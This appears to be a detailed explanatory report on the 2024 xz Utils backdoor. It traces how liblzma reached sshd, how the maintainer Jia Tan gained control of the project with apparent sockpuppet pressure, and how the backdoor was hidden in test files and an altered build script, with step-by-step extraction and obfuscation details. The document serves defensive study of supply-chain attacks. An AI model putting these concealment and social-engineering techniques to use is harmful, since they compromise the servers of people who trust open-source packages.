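# The xz Utils backdoor and the slow takeover of common Linux libraries

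## What xz is and how it reaches a Linux server

In February and March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan published two versions of xz Utils, a small compression package present on most Linux systems, with a backdoor hidden inside. On some of those systems, the backdoor reached sshd, the program that lets administrators log in remotely, and allowed the holder of one secret key to run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). By then, the bad versions had spread little further than the pre-release editions of a few large distributions, the organisations, such as Debian or Fedora, that assemble Linux systems for others to install.

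A compression library ended up inside a login program, where it has no obvious use, through a series of ordinary decisions. Most of them were sensible, and the people who made them had other purposes in mind.

### The format and the library

xz Utils makes files smaller and restores them exactly. One half of it is a command, xz, which people type or scripts run. The other half is liblzma, a library: a file of ready-made functions that other programs call when they have to read or write compressed data themselves. According to the xz Utils README, typical files come out about 30 per cent smaller than with gzip, the older standard tool. Compression takes longer, so the format suits files that one person packs once and a great many people download.

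The project's history file, distributed with xz Utils, traces the work to 2005 and a small group building Tukaani, an offshoot of the Slackware distribution. They wanted the system to fit on a single 700 MiB disc image. Software that filled 1000 MiB when compressed with gzip took roughly 700 MiB with LZMA, an algorithm for which Igor Pavlov had published code. Lasse Collin wrote a script that made Pavlov's tool behave more like gzip. The compression tools outlasted the distribution, which no longer existed by the end of 2007.

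Pavlov's file format came from embedded devices and lacked two things a general format needs: a fixed marker at the start, which programs use to recognise the file type, and a check that reveals damaged data. Collin and Pavlov designed a replacement with some help from others. According to the history file, it took years mostly because Collin was slow to get things done for personal reasons. The first stable specification came out in December 2008. By then the old format was so popular that the new one needed a different suffix, .xz. The library kept its old name, liblzma, because renaming it would have broken programs that already used it.

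Distributions had the most to gain from smaller files because they send the same packages to enormous numbers of machines. In October 2009, Nieder proposed a patch that let Debian's package tool build and unpack installable packages with xz, as it already did with source packages (Nieder, 2009, *dpkg-deb*). The patch called the xz command, and Nieder expected a later version to use liblzma directly. Once the tool that installs all other software depends on a compression format, every machine that uses the tool needs software that can read that format.

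The Linux kernel, the core of the system, followed in January 2011 with XZ Embedded, a decompressor that Collin wrote and documented in *XZ data compression in Linux* (Collin, 2011). In the message that accompanied the code, Collin promised an integrity check and kernel images a few per cent smaller than the kernel's existing LZMA code could produce. The kernel can use XZ Embedded to unpack its own image at boot. The backdoor never touched this decompressor, which is separate from liblzma but had the same maintainer. *XZ data compression in Linux* gives Collin's personal address for bug reports.

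It is hard to put a single number on how much software depends on xz Utils. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites earlier dependency analyses that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages using it. That count probably includes many packages that depend on xz only indirectly. The attacker cared about which programs load liblzma into memory and what privileges those programs have.

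### How sshd came to load liblzma

Most Linux programs get some of their code from shared libraries. Each of these programs carries a list of the libraries it needs, and when it starts, a part of the system called the dynamic linker finds them on disk and loads them into the program's memory. A library can list other libraries, which the linker also loads. Sharing libraries saves space, and replacing a faulty one fixes every program that uses it.

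Linux does not isolate a running program's own code from the code of its libraries. A function in liblzma can open any file that the program may open and alter anything in memory that the program may alter, so the library in effect has the rights of the most powerful program that loads it. A library can also run its own code while the linker is still loading it, so a program that loads liblzma is exposed even if it never compresses anything.

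On a typical server, the program sshd handles remote logins. It is part of OpenSSH, the standard software for this purpose. It listens on the network and starts as root, the account with unlimited rights over the machine, because it must be able to open a session for any user. It also handles each connection before the user has proved who they are. Malicious code inside sshd can therefore receive commands from a stranger and run them as root.

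OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma. As Freund explained, Debian and several other distributions patch sshd so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The notification helps administrators who restart sshd remotely, because they can find out that it failed before they close their only open session. The distributions carried the patch themselves. In *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, the Debian developer Colin Watson, posting as cjwatson (2024), said there was no hope of OpenSSH's own developers accepting it, since they come from the BSD family of systems and have no interest in systemd.

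The convenient way to send the notification was to call a function in libsystemd, systemd's library for other programs. That library also contained functions for reading systemd's log files, which can be compressed, so it linked the compression library liblzma. sshd never reads those logs, but because the linker loads whole libraries, every sshd with the patch started up with liblzma in its memory. One participant in *A backdoor in xz* recalled that the notification functions had been separate until 2014, when systemd's developers merged them into libsystemd.

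The patch could have worked without libsystemd. Solar Designer (2024), replying in the public mailing list thread where Freund had published his findings, quoted systemd's creator, Lennart Poettering. Poettering called the protocol trivial, since the service sends one short text message to a socket whose address systemd has already supplied. He said he advised anyone who needed only this to write it themselves. Watson had looked at the function in libsystemd and thought it was a horrible amount of code to copy. Others in the LWN discussion replied that sshd did not need most of that code, and that each function the patch used could be written in five to ten lines of C.

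Some people had worried about this before the attack. Solar Designer counted 28 lines in the list of libraries that sshd loads on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, and had helped cut that to 13 in a hardened package for Rocky Linux, a rebuild of the same system. Half a year before the backdoor was discovered, he had also changed the package so that a short-lived child process loads libsystemd, notifies systemd and exits. The main sshd process never loads the library. He thought this would have kept the backdoor out of the login procedure, though malicious code would still have run briefly as root and could have altered the sshd file on disk, for example. Red Hat Enterprise Linux never received the backdoored versions.

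Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora among the distributions whose sshd loaded liblzma by this route, and Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS among those that left sshd unpatched. Arch and NixOS also run systemd, so running systemd without the sshd patch was not enough to create this route. Gentoo's security advisory *XZ utils* (2024) gives the absence of this patch as one reason for thinking its users are safe.

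Poettering doubted that sshd would have been out of reach without libsystemd. He argued that another library, libselinux, also pulls in liblzma and gets into sshd through the modules that handle logins. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found that libselinux did not load liblzma on any of them. He added that sshd loads the login modules too late for this backdoor to work, but that the attackers could have designed a different one. Other programs were also worth attacking. A Debian user in the LWN discussion found liblzma in the boot loader and in the tools that manage disks and load kernel modules. The libsystemd route was the best available in early 2024, but it was about to close, because systemd's developers merged a change that March to load compression libraries only on demand.

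### From the upstream repository to a running server

All this concerns a file already on the machine. To get it there, an attacker needs the help of several organisations that do not know him. Farmer points out in a university lecture, *The XZ Utils Backdoor*, that distribution maintainers package components they do not maintain themselves. They take these components from upstream, the original project.

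Upstream keeps its source code in a public repository that records every change. Anyone can read it, but the project's maintainer is responsible for doing so. For most of the life of xz, Collin was the maintainer.

To publish a version, the maintainer makes a release tarball, an archive of the source files, and signs it with a cryptographic key. The tarball normally contains files that are missing from the repository. xz uses a tool called GNU autoconf to work out how to build on a given system, and Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script* that projects using autoconf usually add the resulting scripts only to the tarball. A packager who compares the tarball with the repository will therefore find differences even in an honest release. The signature proves only who made the archive and that nobody has altered it since. Jia Tan made and signed the tarballs of both backdoored versions, so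 a packager who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

Next, a package maintainer imports the tarball, adds build instructions and sometimes patches, and has the distribution's machines compile it. For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from Alpine, Arch, Debian, Ubuntu and Wolfi about how they guard against malicious code. Most named signatures and reproducible builds. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets an identical result, so comparing results exposes a tampered build machine. If the malicious code is already in the source, however, the results will still match because both builds include it.

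Only Wolfi, a young distribution, scanned its packages for malware. Its tool, Malcontent, compares each new version with the previous one and holds back an update that triggers new serious alerts. Vu and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company behind Wolfi, tested this method on ten projects in which they had planted malware. Malcontent flagged four of the ten malicious updates and eight of thirty harmless ones.

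Debian adds a new version first to its unstable branch, which developers and adventurous users run, then to testing, and only after a long wait to stable, the edition meant for servers. Some of the maintainers in the study saw this delay as a defence, and it was one in the case of xz. But it works only if somebody runs the early version and notices something odd, and the first stages go quickly. According to Cox's timeline, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, and Debian added it to unstable two days later and to testing on 5 March.

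People then use the distribution's packages to build base images, which are ready-made file systems for starting a server or a container (an isolated environment that holds a program together with the libraries it needs). A new version can spread quickly at this stage. Arch Linux's *The xz package has been backdoored* lists an installation disc, two virtual machine images and every container image made between 24 February and 28 March as containing the affected xz packages. Arch later concluded that its binaries had never contained the malicious code, because the build script inserted it only when it detected a Debian or Fedora style of package build. If they had contained it, a corrected package would not have been enough. Users would have had to fetch a new image and rebuild everything based on the old one.

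Whoever sets up a server or an AI cluster usually picks a base image by name and accepts the libraries that come with it. The machine's update tool later verifies the distribution's signature on each new package, which confirms where the package came from. None of these steps requires anyone to read liblzma's code. The checks show that each party passed on what it received, but they all depend on the judgement of whoever approved the code upstream.

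### What a maintainer can do

Anyone can write a change to a project like xz and submit it, but the change goes into a release only if a maintainer merges it. Until then, the contributor can only ask, argue and send reminders.

A maintainer can merge changes, including their own, without anyone's approval. They decide when to make a release, build the tarball on their own computer and sign it. They also receive the bug reports, so a user who notices something strange may well report it to the person who caused it. When a maintainer asks a distribution to take a new version, the request carries the project's authority.

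A project's owner can hand over write access to the repository, the right to publish releases, the address for bug reports and control of the website separately, and Collin kept some of this control. He states in *xz backdoor*, the page he put up after the discovery, that only he ever had access to the project's main website and its own code server. Jia Tan could reach only what the project kept on GitHub, the commercial code-hosting site, and one subdomain whose pages GitHub served. That access was enough for the attack because it included the power to publish a release. The AUTHORS file in xz Utils came to list Lasse Collin and Jia Tan as its developers and maintainers, so a packager who wondered about the signature on version 5.6.0 could have checked the signer's name there.

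## October 2021 to January 2024: how Jia Tan gained control of xz

Jia Tan first contributed to xz on 29 October 2021, sending a settings file for text editors to xz-devel, the project's mailing list. A second patch, for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, followed a month later. Cox, who collected these exchanges in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, sees nothing wrong with these patches or the next few, even in retrospect.

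The GitHub account behind the name, JiaT75, dates from 26 January 2021, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky. From early 2022 the account also sent changes to other projects, including documentation for the C++ programming language. Securelist counts more than 500 patches in all, a record that would have made the new contributor look like a busy and fairly ordinary programmer.

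He also began commenting on other people's code on xz-devel in November 2021. In *Wolves in the Repository*, a study of the attack based on the project's records, Przymus and Durieux (2025) judged these reviews reasonable, even where the code was complicated.

On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit (a recorded change to the repository) that carried Jia Tan's email address. It added checks for missing input to a part of liblzma. By late April, Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024) dates the first commit to June, which makes it look as though a round of complaints that spring had led Collin to start accepting Jia Tan's commits. Boehs probably missed the February commit because it gave the author's name only as jiat75.

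### The change to libarchive

In 2021 Jia Tan also contributed to libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files. He proposed adding error text to a warning that libarchive's command-line tool, bsdtar, prints when unpacking goes wrong. Boehs noticed that the change also replaced a function called safe_fprintf with a less safe one, though its title did not mention this. libarchive's developers merged it without discussion. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) quotes Ars Technica's description of this as the account's first known commit to an open source project, and as suspicious in retrospect. James (2024), writing on Fedora's developer list, dated the account's last libarchive commits to November 2021, about when its work on xz began.

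The safe function neutralises unprintable characters before printing text, while the ordinary one prints them unchanged. An archive built to cause an error could therefore, in principle, have sent control codes to the user's terminal. *libarchive remove potential backdoor.patch* (Maste, 2024) restored the safe function for error messages by removing two lines and adding three. The name of the file inside the archive, which an attacker can choose freely, already went through the safe function before this repair.

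The change weakened libarchive, but an attacker would have gained little from it. Jia Tan may have been testing how closely reviewers read, though a careless beginner could have written the same lines.

### The complaints of spring and summer 2022

On 19 April 2022 Jia Tan posted a patch to the project's mailing list that let programs describe liblzma's compression settings as a line of text. Eight days later someone called Jigar Kumar, who had not posted there before, replied that at the project's pace users would wait years for it. The next day Kumar added, "There is no reason to think anything is coming soon." Cox's timeline dates Kumar's first message to 22 April, but the time stamps Securelist reproduces put the two messages on 27 and 28 April.

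On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a separate version of the library that Collin was also responsible for. It was a fair question, because improvements that another contributor had sent in early in 2021 were still waiting. Collin apologised the same day. He wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future, and that something had to change because his own resources were too limited.

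Kumar complained about the April patch again on 27 May, and on 7 June joined Ens's discussion: "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues. He reminded people that xz was "an unpaid hobby project" and mentioned again that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

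Kumar replied on 14 June, accusing Collin of choking his own repository and asking why he was waiting to change maintainer. A week later Ens said he was sorry to hear about Collin's health, but that Collin should be aware of his limits because "the community desires more". Ens suggested that he hand over either the C version or the Java one. The next day, Kumar asked Jia Tan directly why he could not commit the patch himself. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

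Kumar insulted Collin, while Ens sounded concerned and used something Collin had disclosed thirteen days earlier as a reason for him to step back. The mailing list was so quiet that two people could make it seem full of impatient users. They called for a new maintainer, and Jia Tan, a capable contributor, was already doing some of the work.

It is hard to tell how far this changed Collin's mind. Cox states in his timeline that the pressure worked. But Collin had already offered Jia Tan the prospect of a bigger role on 19 May, when Kumar had complained about slowness but nobody had yet called for a new maintainer. Collin also wrote on the list that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer or passing the projects on completely, but that such a person would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest. Jia Tan appeared to have all three. The complaints made delay unpleasant for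 Collin and probably hurried a decision he was already inclined to make.

### Why the accounts look false

Several things suggest that Kumar and Ens were sockpuppets, false identities that their operator presents as independent people. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data that hackers have stolen from websites and leaked. An address used for years usually turns up in such a leak. Securelist found that Tan, Ens and Kumar all had addresses in the same format, a name with digits at a free mail provider, and that all three made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. Kumar's six messages to the list were all complaints, and the name disappeared after June 2022.

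Cox's timeline shows none of these addresses returning to the list, but Ens wrote to Collin again on 5 March 2024, ten days after the first backdoored release. Ens asked when the next Java version would come out and why it compressed so much more slowly than xz. This could be a real user with a long-standing interest in the Java version, or an operator keeping an old identity active.

None of these signs would prove much alone, since plenty of real people open a new address for a mailing list, write imperfect English and lose interest after two months. The combination is persuasive, above all because the complaints helped Jia Tan, who later planted a backdoor. In a March 2024 discussion among Debian's developers, *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, Lucas (2024) called Kumar a likely fake and only wondered whether Ens was one too. Securelist allows that both may have been strangers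 whose complaints happened to suit Jia Tan. Przymus and Durieux found other accounts with similarly narrow activity but no direct link between them.

### What Jia Tan could do, and from when

By September 2022 Jia Tan was speaking for the project. On 27 September he told the mailing list what version 5.4.0 would contain, that it was due in December, and which open problems he was tracking. He gained formal powers one at a time over the next sixteen months.

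Jia Tan first needed a place in the project's GitHub organisation. According to Cox's timeline, he joined it on 28 October 2022, though membership by itself gives no special access. Przymus and Durieux write that he created both the organisation and its xz repository on 12 December, and so owned them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because an owner decides who else gets in. In both, development was moving from Collin's own server to GitHub, where Jia Tan had a say.

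On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with a shared one that forwarded every message to both men. Jia Tan then learned of problems as soon as Collin did, including any security flaws reported privately. Collin stopped the forwarding on 30 March 2024, the day after Freund's disclosure, as he records in *xz backdoor*. According to Przymus and Durieux, during the move to GitHub Jia Tan himself set up the form for reporting problems there so that it gave his address instead of Collin's.

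On 30 December 2022, fourteen months after his first patch, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes straight into the repository. This is the first firm evidence that he had write access. Collin often read his changes afterwards, but Jia Tan no longer had to wait for him before merging them.

Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases in two steps, which most accounts treat as one. On 18 March 2023 he tagged version 5.4.2, marking in the repository the exact code that made up the release. According to Collin's later review notes on the project's site, Tukaani, Jia Tan signed this tag, but Collin made and signed the tarball. Cox nevertheless counts 5.4.2 as the first release that Jia Tan built. Przymus and Durieux date the first release even earlier, to 13 December 2022, which also conflicts with Collin's notes. Before the backdoored releases, the tarballs that Jia Tan made himself were those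 for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6.

The second step was far more useful to an attacker than the first, because a tarball can contain files that aren't in the repository. Collin checked those five releases after the backdoor was discovered and found nothing malicious in them. They still helped the attacker, because by 2024 packagers were used to sound releases signed by Jia Tan.

Two days after tagging 5.4.2, Jia Tan changed the project's entry in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large amounts of malformed data to open source programs and reports any crash to the project's contact. According to Boehs, the change replaced Collin with Jia Tan as the primary contact. If one of Jia Tan's later changes caused an odd crash, he would be among the first to know and could explain it away or fix it before anyone else looked.

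That July, Jia Tan also had OSS-Fuzz build xz without ifunc, a GNU feature that chooses between versions of a function when a program starts. A contributor called Hans Jansen had added ifunc support to xz in June, and the backdoor later needed it. Jia Tan said he made the OSS-Fuzz change because ifunc clashed with a tool for finding memory errors. Cox says the change may have been innocent, while Boehs thinks it was deliberate.

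Jia Tan gained control of the website last. On 19 January 2024 he moved the xz pages, which users and packagers consulted for information about the project, to GitHub's hosting service, where he could edit them. Collin had presumably set up the subdomain, xz.tukaani.org, that sent visitors there. Przymus and Durieux noticed that the request behind the move came from an account without the long public record that most other participants had. By then Jia Tan could also change the code, release it and receive complaints about it.

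### The project's records in numbers

For *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux assembled 1,020 commits, 307 mailing list messages and 2,944 events from GitHub, such as comments and proposed changes. They read and labelled the interactions by hand, and used a program to sort 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations. They also looked up 62 email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of leaked accounts.

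Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022. In 2023 he did most of the project's upkeep, including releases, translations, the build system, automatic tests and answers to users. Early in 2024 he went back to writing code. Over the whole period, he changed more lines of documentation and translation than of source code. Przymus and Durieux think this was deliberate, since such work keeps a contributor visible and draws little scrutiny. They also suspect that he used machine translation, because he probably could not have known so many languages.

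Collin's notes on Tukaani suggest a more ordinary explanation for that last point. He compared the translations in three recent releases with the files of the Translation Project, the outside volunteers who supply them. The only differences he found had clear reasons, and many were in spacing. A good part of the lines counted as Jia Tan's translations were therefore probably other people's work that he had imported, since a commit record shows who added a line to the repository, and that person often didn't write it.

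The project became more active after Jia Tan's first accepted commit. In the following months, eight new people wrote to a mailing list that had previously had 29 active users, though six of the eight were active only in that period. Collin also gave more credit than ever. Przymus and Durieux counted 65 commits with a message of thanks, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years and a previous high of 49. In the next phase, after the move to GitHub, 17 people took part, and 13 of them had accounts from before 2021 with long histories. Most of the people Jia Tan dealt with were therefore probably real developers with an honest interest in xz, and they made his position look normal.

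Boehs counts 276 commits under Jia Tan's email address. Only eight of them, about 3%, were malicious, and all eight date from 2024. A reviewer who checked twenty of the commits at random would have had a better than even chance of finding no malicious ones.

The researchers acknowledge their study's limits. It covers a single attack, and they knew how it ended when they labelled the events. They had only part of the project's chat history and no access to private conversations. That gap is serious because Collin and Jia Tan did much of their work together off the mailing list, and outsiders cannot tell what they said about roles and access.

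### What anyone could have noticed

The best evidence of the quality of Jia Tan's work comes from Collin, whom he deceived. After the discovery, Collin reviewed the commits from December 2022 onwards one by one and marked the great majority as fine. The faults he lists are ordinary: a memory leak in a test, a copying mistake that broke a header file, and a small regression from January 2023 that remained until November. Some large changes to the decoder look alarming to an outsider, but Collin had asked for them.

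Jia Tan and Collin also disagreed, mostly over taste. Jia Tan wanted some tests to use the library's internal headers, and he wanted additions to its programming interface that Collin thought useless. In both cases he persisted until Collin gave in. Collin records nothing technically wrong with the additions, and maintainers often have this sort of argument with honest colleagues, so these disputes don't show that Jia Tan was practising how to wear down a tired man.

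Collin had something closer to a warning before the release of 5.4.5, when he noticed that the tarballs had the wrong file permissions and owner numbers. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had used the standard command for making a tarball instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit to that, although doing so would have been the easiest way to stop Collin's questions. Collin compared the tarball with one he had made himself, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. He was therefore still checking Jia Tan's archives at that point, and the same comparison on 5.6.0, the first backdoored version, might have revealed the altered build file.

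A reader commenting on LWN argued that the attacker was not careful enough to survive proper vetting, and pointed to the sockpuppets, the mysterious test files and the misleading commit messages. The sockpuppets were visible in 2022, but the test files that carried the backdoor arrived only in February 2024. The clearest early case of a misleading description was the change to libarchive, another project, where Collin had no reason to look. Another participant, helsleym, wrote in *A backdoor in xz* that it was chilling how much of the help had happened off the list, where others could not examine it, but granted that it must have seemed innocuous to Collin. Przymus and Durieux mention rapid gains in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project as possible warning signs, but concede that enthusiastic newcomers often show both.

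A maintainer could have caught some of this with a stricter rule, such as refusing to discuss a handover with anyone who has no history, or asking to meet a new co-maintainer on video. Either rule would also have shut out honest contributors who like their privacy, and a patient attacker would have prepared for it. Before 2024, few volunteers maintaining a compression library had reason to consider such rules.

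*Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, describes Collin as a burned-out volunteer whom the attacker manipulated into giving up the code. The manipulation is clear, but "giving up" goes too far, because Collin remained an active developer. He rewrote parts of Jia Tan's changes, merged a large rearrangement of the checksum code on 11 January 2024 over his colleague's initial objections, and wrote most of a new filter for RISC-V processors that same month. He did give up being the only person who could approve changes and publish releases. By then he trusted Jia Tan completely, and on 20 March 2024 he sent the Linux kernel's developers a patch, *MAINTAINERS*, that named Jia Tan as the other maintainer of the upstream project.

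It is hard to say what Collin should have done instead. The Debian developer Russ Allbery, whom Lucas quotes, wrote on the night of the disclosure that Collin had tried to follow the usual advice to overloaded maintainers, which is to take on a partner and keep the work moving even when there is no time to check every detail. Allbery added that fear of this outcome is why many maintainers refuse help and leave would-be helpers to start a rival copy of the project.

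## February and March 2024: how the backdoor was hidden in the release

By February 2024, Jia Tan could both add files to the public repository and make the tarballs that distributions downloaded. He split the backdoor between the repository and the tarballs. On 23 February he added a group of test files to the repository, two of which hid the harmful machine code and the scripts that would install it. A day later he published version 5.6.0, whose tarball contained an altered build file, build-to-host.m4, with a line that ran the scripts hidden in the test files.

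The backdoor needed both the test files in the repository and the trigger code in the tarball's build files. Someone reading the repository would have seen unreadable test files and a normal build system. The tarball's build files contained some cryptic lines but not the backdoor itself. After some discussion, the project left the malicious commits in its history. Collin notes in *xz backdoor* that the files are harmless without the trigger code, which never entered the repository.

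### The test files

A decompression library has to cope with damaged and unusual input, so its developers collect sample files, some that should unpack properly and some that should fail. xz had a directory of these long before Jia Tan arrived. Its README, which Cox quotes in *The xz attack shell script*, said that people had made many of the files by hand with a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes, and that there was no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer would normally ask where a binary file in a repository came from, but the README already contained an explanation for these.

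The new files blended in with the other test files, and the commit that added them had an unremarkable title, "Tests: Add a few test files." One file, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, was described as three compressed streams with the middle one damaged. This was true, but a single command could reverse the damage. The other, good-large_compressed.lzma, passed for a large valid sample.

*Build Code is Still Code*, a 2026 paper on poisoned build systems, describes what developers usually expect of a build: compiling reads source code and produces a program, and testing reads that program and the test files and produces a report. If that holds, the worst a bad test file can do is make a test fail. The build scripts in Jia Tan's tarball broke this assumption by reading test files while preparing and compiling the library.

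Freund wrote in his disclosure that no test in 5.6.0 used the two files. Collin explains in his review notes on Tukaani that the project's test script selects files by name pattern, so xz tries to decompress any added file whose name matches. Freund probably meant that no test had been written specifically for these files. Jia Tan added such a test in March, which checked that xz could unpack the first stream of the corrupt file, and Collin lists that commit among the malicious ones.

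Preparations had started at least a month before the release. The repository log that oogali (2024) published in *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* shows that Jia Tan added test files for the new RISC-V filter on 22 January and replaced them a day later with versions that used a smaller dictionary, the stretch of earlier data that a compressor refers back to. Collin marks a commit from that month as the first to prepare for the backdoor. He recalls mentioning the dictionary size himself, which gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update something. The scripts in the two backdoored releases never read the RISC-V files, so it is unclear what they were for.

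### The altered build file

One script that autoconf adds to the tarball, configure, examines the machine and writes a Makefile, the list of commands for compiling the program. Autoconf assembles configure from smaller files whose names end in .m4. Several of these come from other GNU projects, and a command copies them in when a maintainer prepares a release, so they too are missing from the repository.

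build-to-host.m4 is one of them. The genuine file belongs to Gnulib, a GNU collection of shared code, and sjw, a participant in Freund's mailing list thread, compared it with the copy in the xz tarball. The attacker's copy was 27 lines longer. Its serial number had gone from 3 to 30, which made it look like a newer edition. GNU's tools also use this number to tell which of two copies is more recent, so the jump may have protected the altered copy from replacement by a packager's own. Cox found the additions fairly plausible for anyone who thought to check. A comment about standard macros stands above the line that looks for the test file, and a variable with "prefix" in its name actually holds a file's suffix.

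Jia Tan had also added build-to-host.m4 to .gitignore, the list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) calls this an essential step in the preparation. Collin thinks the entry was correct, because the release command adds the file together with several other .m4 files that don't belong in the repository either. He is surely right that an honest maintainer would have done the same, so the entry would not have been a useful warning.

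Comparing the tarball with the repository would have exposed the file, but alongside the harmless differences that usually exist between the two. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer's audit of the Debian package, found that a later, clean xz tarball still contained extra version information and many ready-made configuration files. In *A backdoor in xz*, the commenter mjg59 saw the largely expected mismatch between tarball and repository as the only red flag.

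For each release, GitHub also automatically offers source archives made from the repository, and Freund noticed that the malicious line was missing from those for 5.6.0. Lins and colleagues count four more archives that the project uploaded by hand, each with a signature. A packager who took the more careful route of insisting on a signed archive would therefore have received the trigger, which the automatic archives lacked.

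Some distributions generate a new configure script instead of trusting the one in the tarball. Debian did this with the backdoored versions, but as Adrian Bunk (2024) pointed out on a Debian mailing list, this did not keep the backdoor out, because the new script was generated from the same .m4 files, including the altered one. Bunk attached build-to-host.m4 to his message and challenged readers to find the malicious part without reading anyone else's description. The challenge was fair, since the file was source code in the form that programmers edit, and anyone could read it.

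### From the marker to the object file

Cox and the security researcher Gynvael Coldwind each analyzed the scripts within days of the disclosure. Coldwind's analysis, which Solar Designer posted to the same thread, focuses on how each stage hides the next. The stages all rely on ordinary command-line tools that a build machine is likely to have, including xz itself.

The altered lines in configure first search the source files for a line ending in four hash signs, five letters or digits, and four more hash signs. This marker appears only in the corrupt test file. build-to-host.m4 does not contain that file's name, so a reviewer who searched the build system for mentions of the new test files would have found nothing there.

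configure then swaps four byte values throughout the file, exchanging tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores. This repairs the damaged stream. The xz command decompresses it, and out comes a short script, which configure passes straight to the shell to run. Even the name of the xz command is missing from these lines, because configure takes it from the end of the test file's name.

The short script only unpacks a longer one from the large test file. In version 5.6.1, it decompresses that file, then repeats two steps sixteen times: skip 1,024 bytes and keep the next 2,048. It then skips another 1,024 bytes and keeps a final 939. The skipped parts are padding, and Coldwind found that the first is the letter A repeated 1,024 times. The kept pieces total 33,707 bytes.

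The next step uses the command "tail -c +31233". Because of the plus sign, the output starts at byte 31,233, so the command drops the first 31,232 bytes and leaves 2,475. Coldwind reads it this way, but Cox mistakenly says that it keeps the last 31,233 bytes. The sizes also support Coldwind's reading. The 2,475 bytes hold the longer script in compressed form, while the 31,232 bytes hold the backdoor's machine code, which could not have fit in the smaller part. Freund's copy of that code, compressed with gzip, was 36,487 bytes.

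The 2,475 bytes are still encoded with a substitution cipher, which replaces each byte value with another. Cox suggests the cipher was there to keep anyone who happened to cut out exactly this piece from recognising it as compressed data. The short script undoes the cipher and decompresses the result, and then the longer script runs.

That script runs twice, which confused even people studying it closely. In Freund's thread, Rein Fernhout worked out the order of events and asked whether it could be right, and Cox's walkthrough confirms it.

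The script first runs at the end of configure. It checks that the build is one it targets, then edits the Makefile for liblzma, inserting lines at scattered points so that nobody would see them together. These lines add settings with names like those of real ones, but one whose name suggests a test directory refers to the corrupt test file. While the library compiles, the added lines repeat the whole extraction. The script also changes the linker's settings so that the backdoor runs early enough when a program loads liblzma.

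The script runs a second time during compilation, after the compiler has produced the genuine object files, the compiled pieces that the linker joins into a library. This time it decrypts the 31,232 bytes it skipped before, using a variant of the RC4 cipher written in awk, a text-processing language. In version 5.6.1, decompressing the result produces an 88,664-byte object file called liblzma_la-crc64-fast.o. The genuine file is called liblzma_la-crc64_fast.o, with an underscore instead of the last hyphen.

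To connect the new object file to the library, the script makes an edited copy of crc64_fast.c, the source file for one of liblzma's checksums. The original code checks what the processor supports and uses ifunc to select the faster or slower version of the checksum. The edited copy calls a function in the backdoor to do that check. The script passes the copy directly to the compiler, leaving the source file on disk unchanged. It also has the compiler record the original file name, which is what a debugger will later show.

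If any of this fails, the script puts the genuine object files back and the build continues normally. If it succeeds, the script deletes its backups. Either way, the packager gets a working liblzma and no error message.

### Which builds received the backdoor

The longer script stops without a message unless the build meets several conditions. The build must target x86-64 Linux because the object file contains machine code for that processor. It must use the gcc compiler and the GNU linker, presumably because the attacker had planned to merge the object files with those two, and another tool might have produced a visible error. It must also have ifunc switched on and produce a shared library, since the backdoor depended on both.

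Further checks confirm that the source and the Makefile contain the exact text the script will edit. One looks for a file named crc_x86_clmul.h. Collin had given the file that name in January, as part of the rearrangement that Jia Tan had at first opposed. Cox assumes that the attacker had been working on the backdoor well before then and had to adapt it to the new name. It is unknown whether this was one reason for Jia Tan's opposition.

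The condition that helped the attacker most was a check for package builds. The script continues only if it finds the file debian/rules, which belongs to a Debian package build, or a setting that appears when someone builds an RPM package (the format Fedora and Red Hat use) for x86-64. Those are also the distribution families in which sshd was likely to load liblzma. A developer who unpacked the tarball and compiled it directly got a clean library. Freund believed the condition was there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce, and it would have done so, because most people who suspect a library start by building it themselves.

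### What changed in version 5.6.1

Jia Tan published version 5.6.1 on 9 March, two weeks after 5.6.0, because a fault in the object file triggered warnings from Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors. To fix it, he had to replace both test files, which was odd because such samples are supposed to stay unchanged. In the commit message, quoted in Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, he said he had generated the originals from random data on his own machine and had now used a constant seed to make the files easier to reproduce. Reproducing them would also require the program that used the seed, which a reviewer could have asked to see, although the explanation sounded like good practice.

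The method of extraction stayed the same, although most of the numbers changed.

| | 5.6.0 | 5.6.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final piece taken from the large file, in bytes | 724 | 939 |
| All pieces together | 33,492 | 33,707 |
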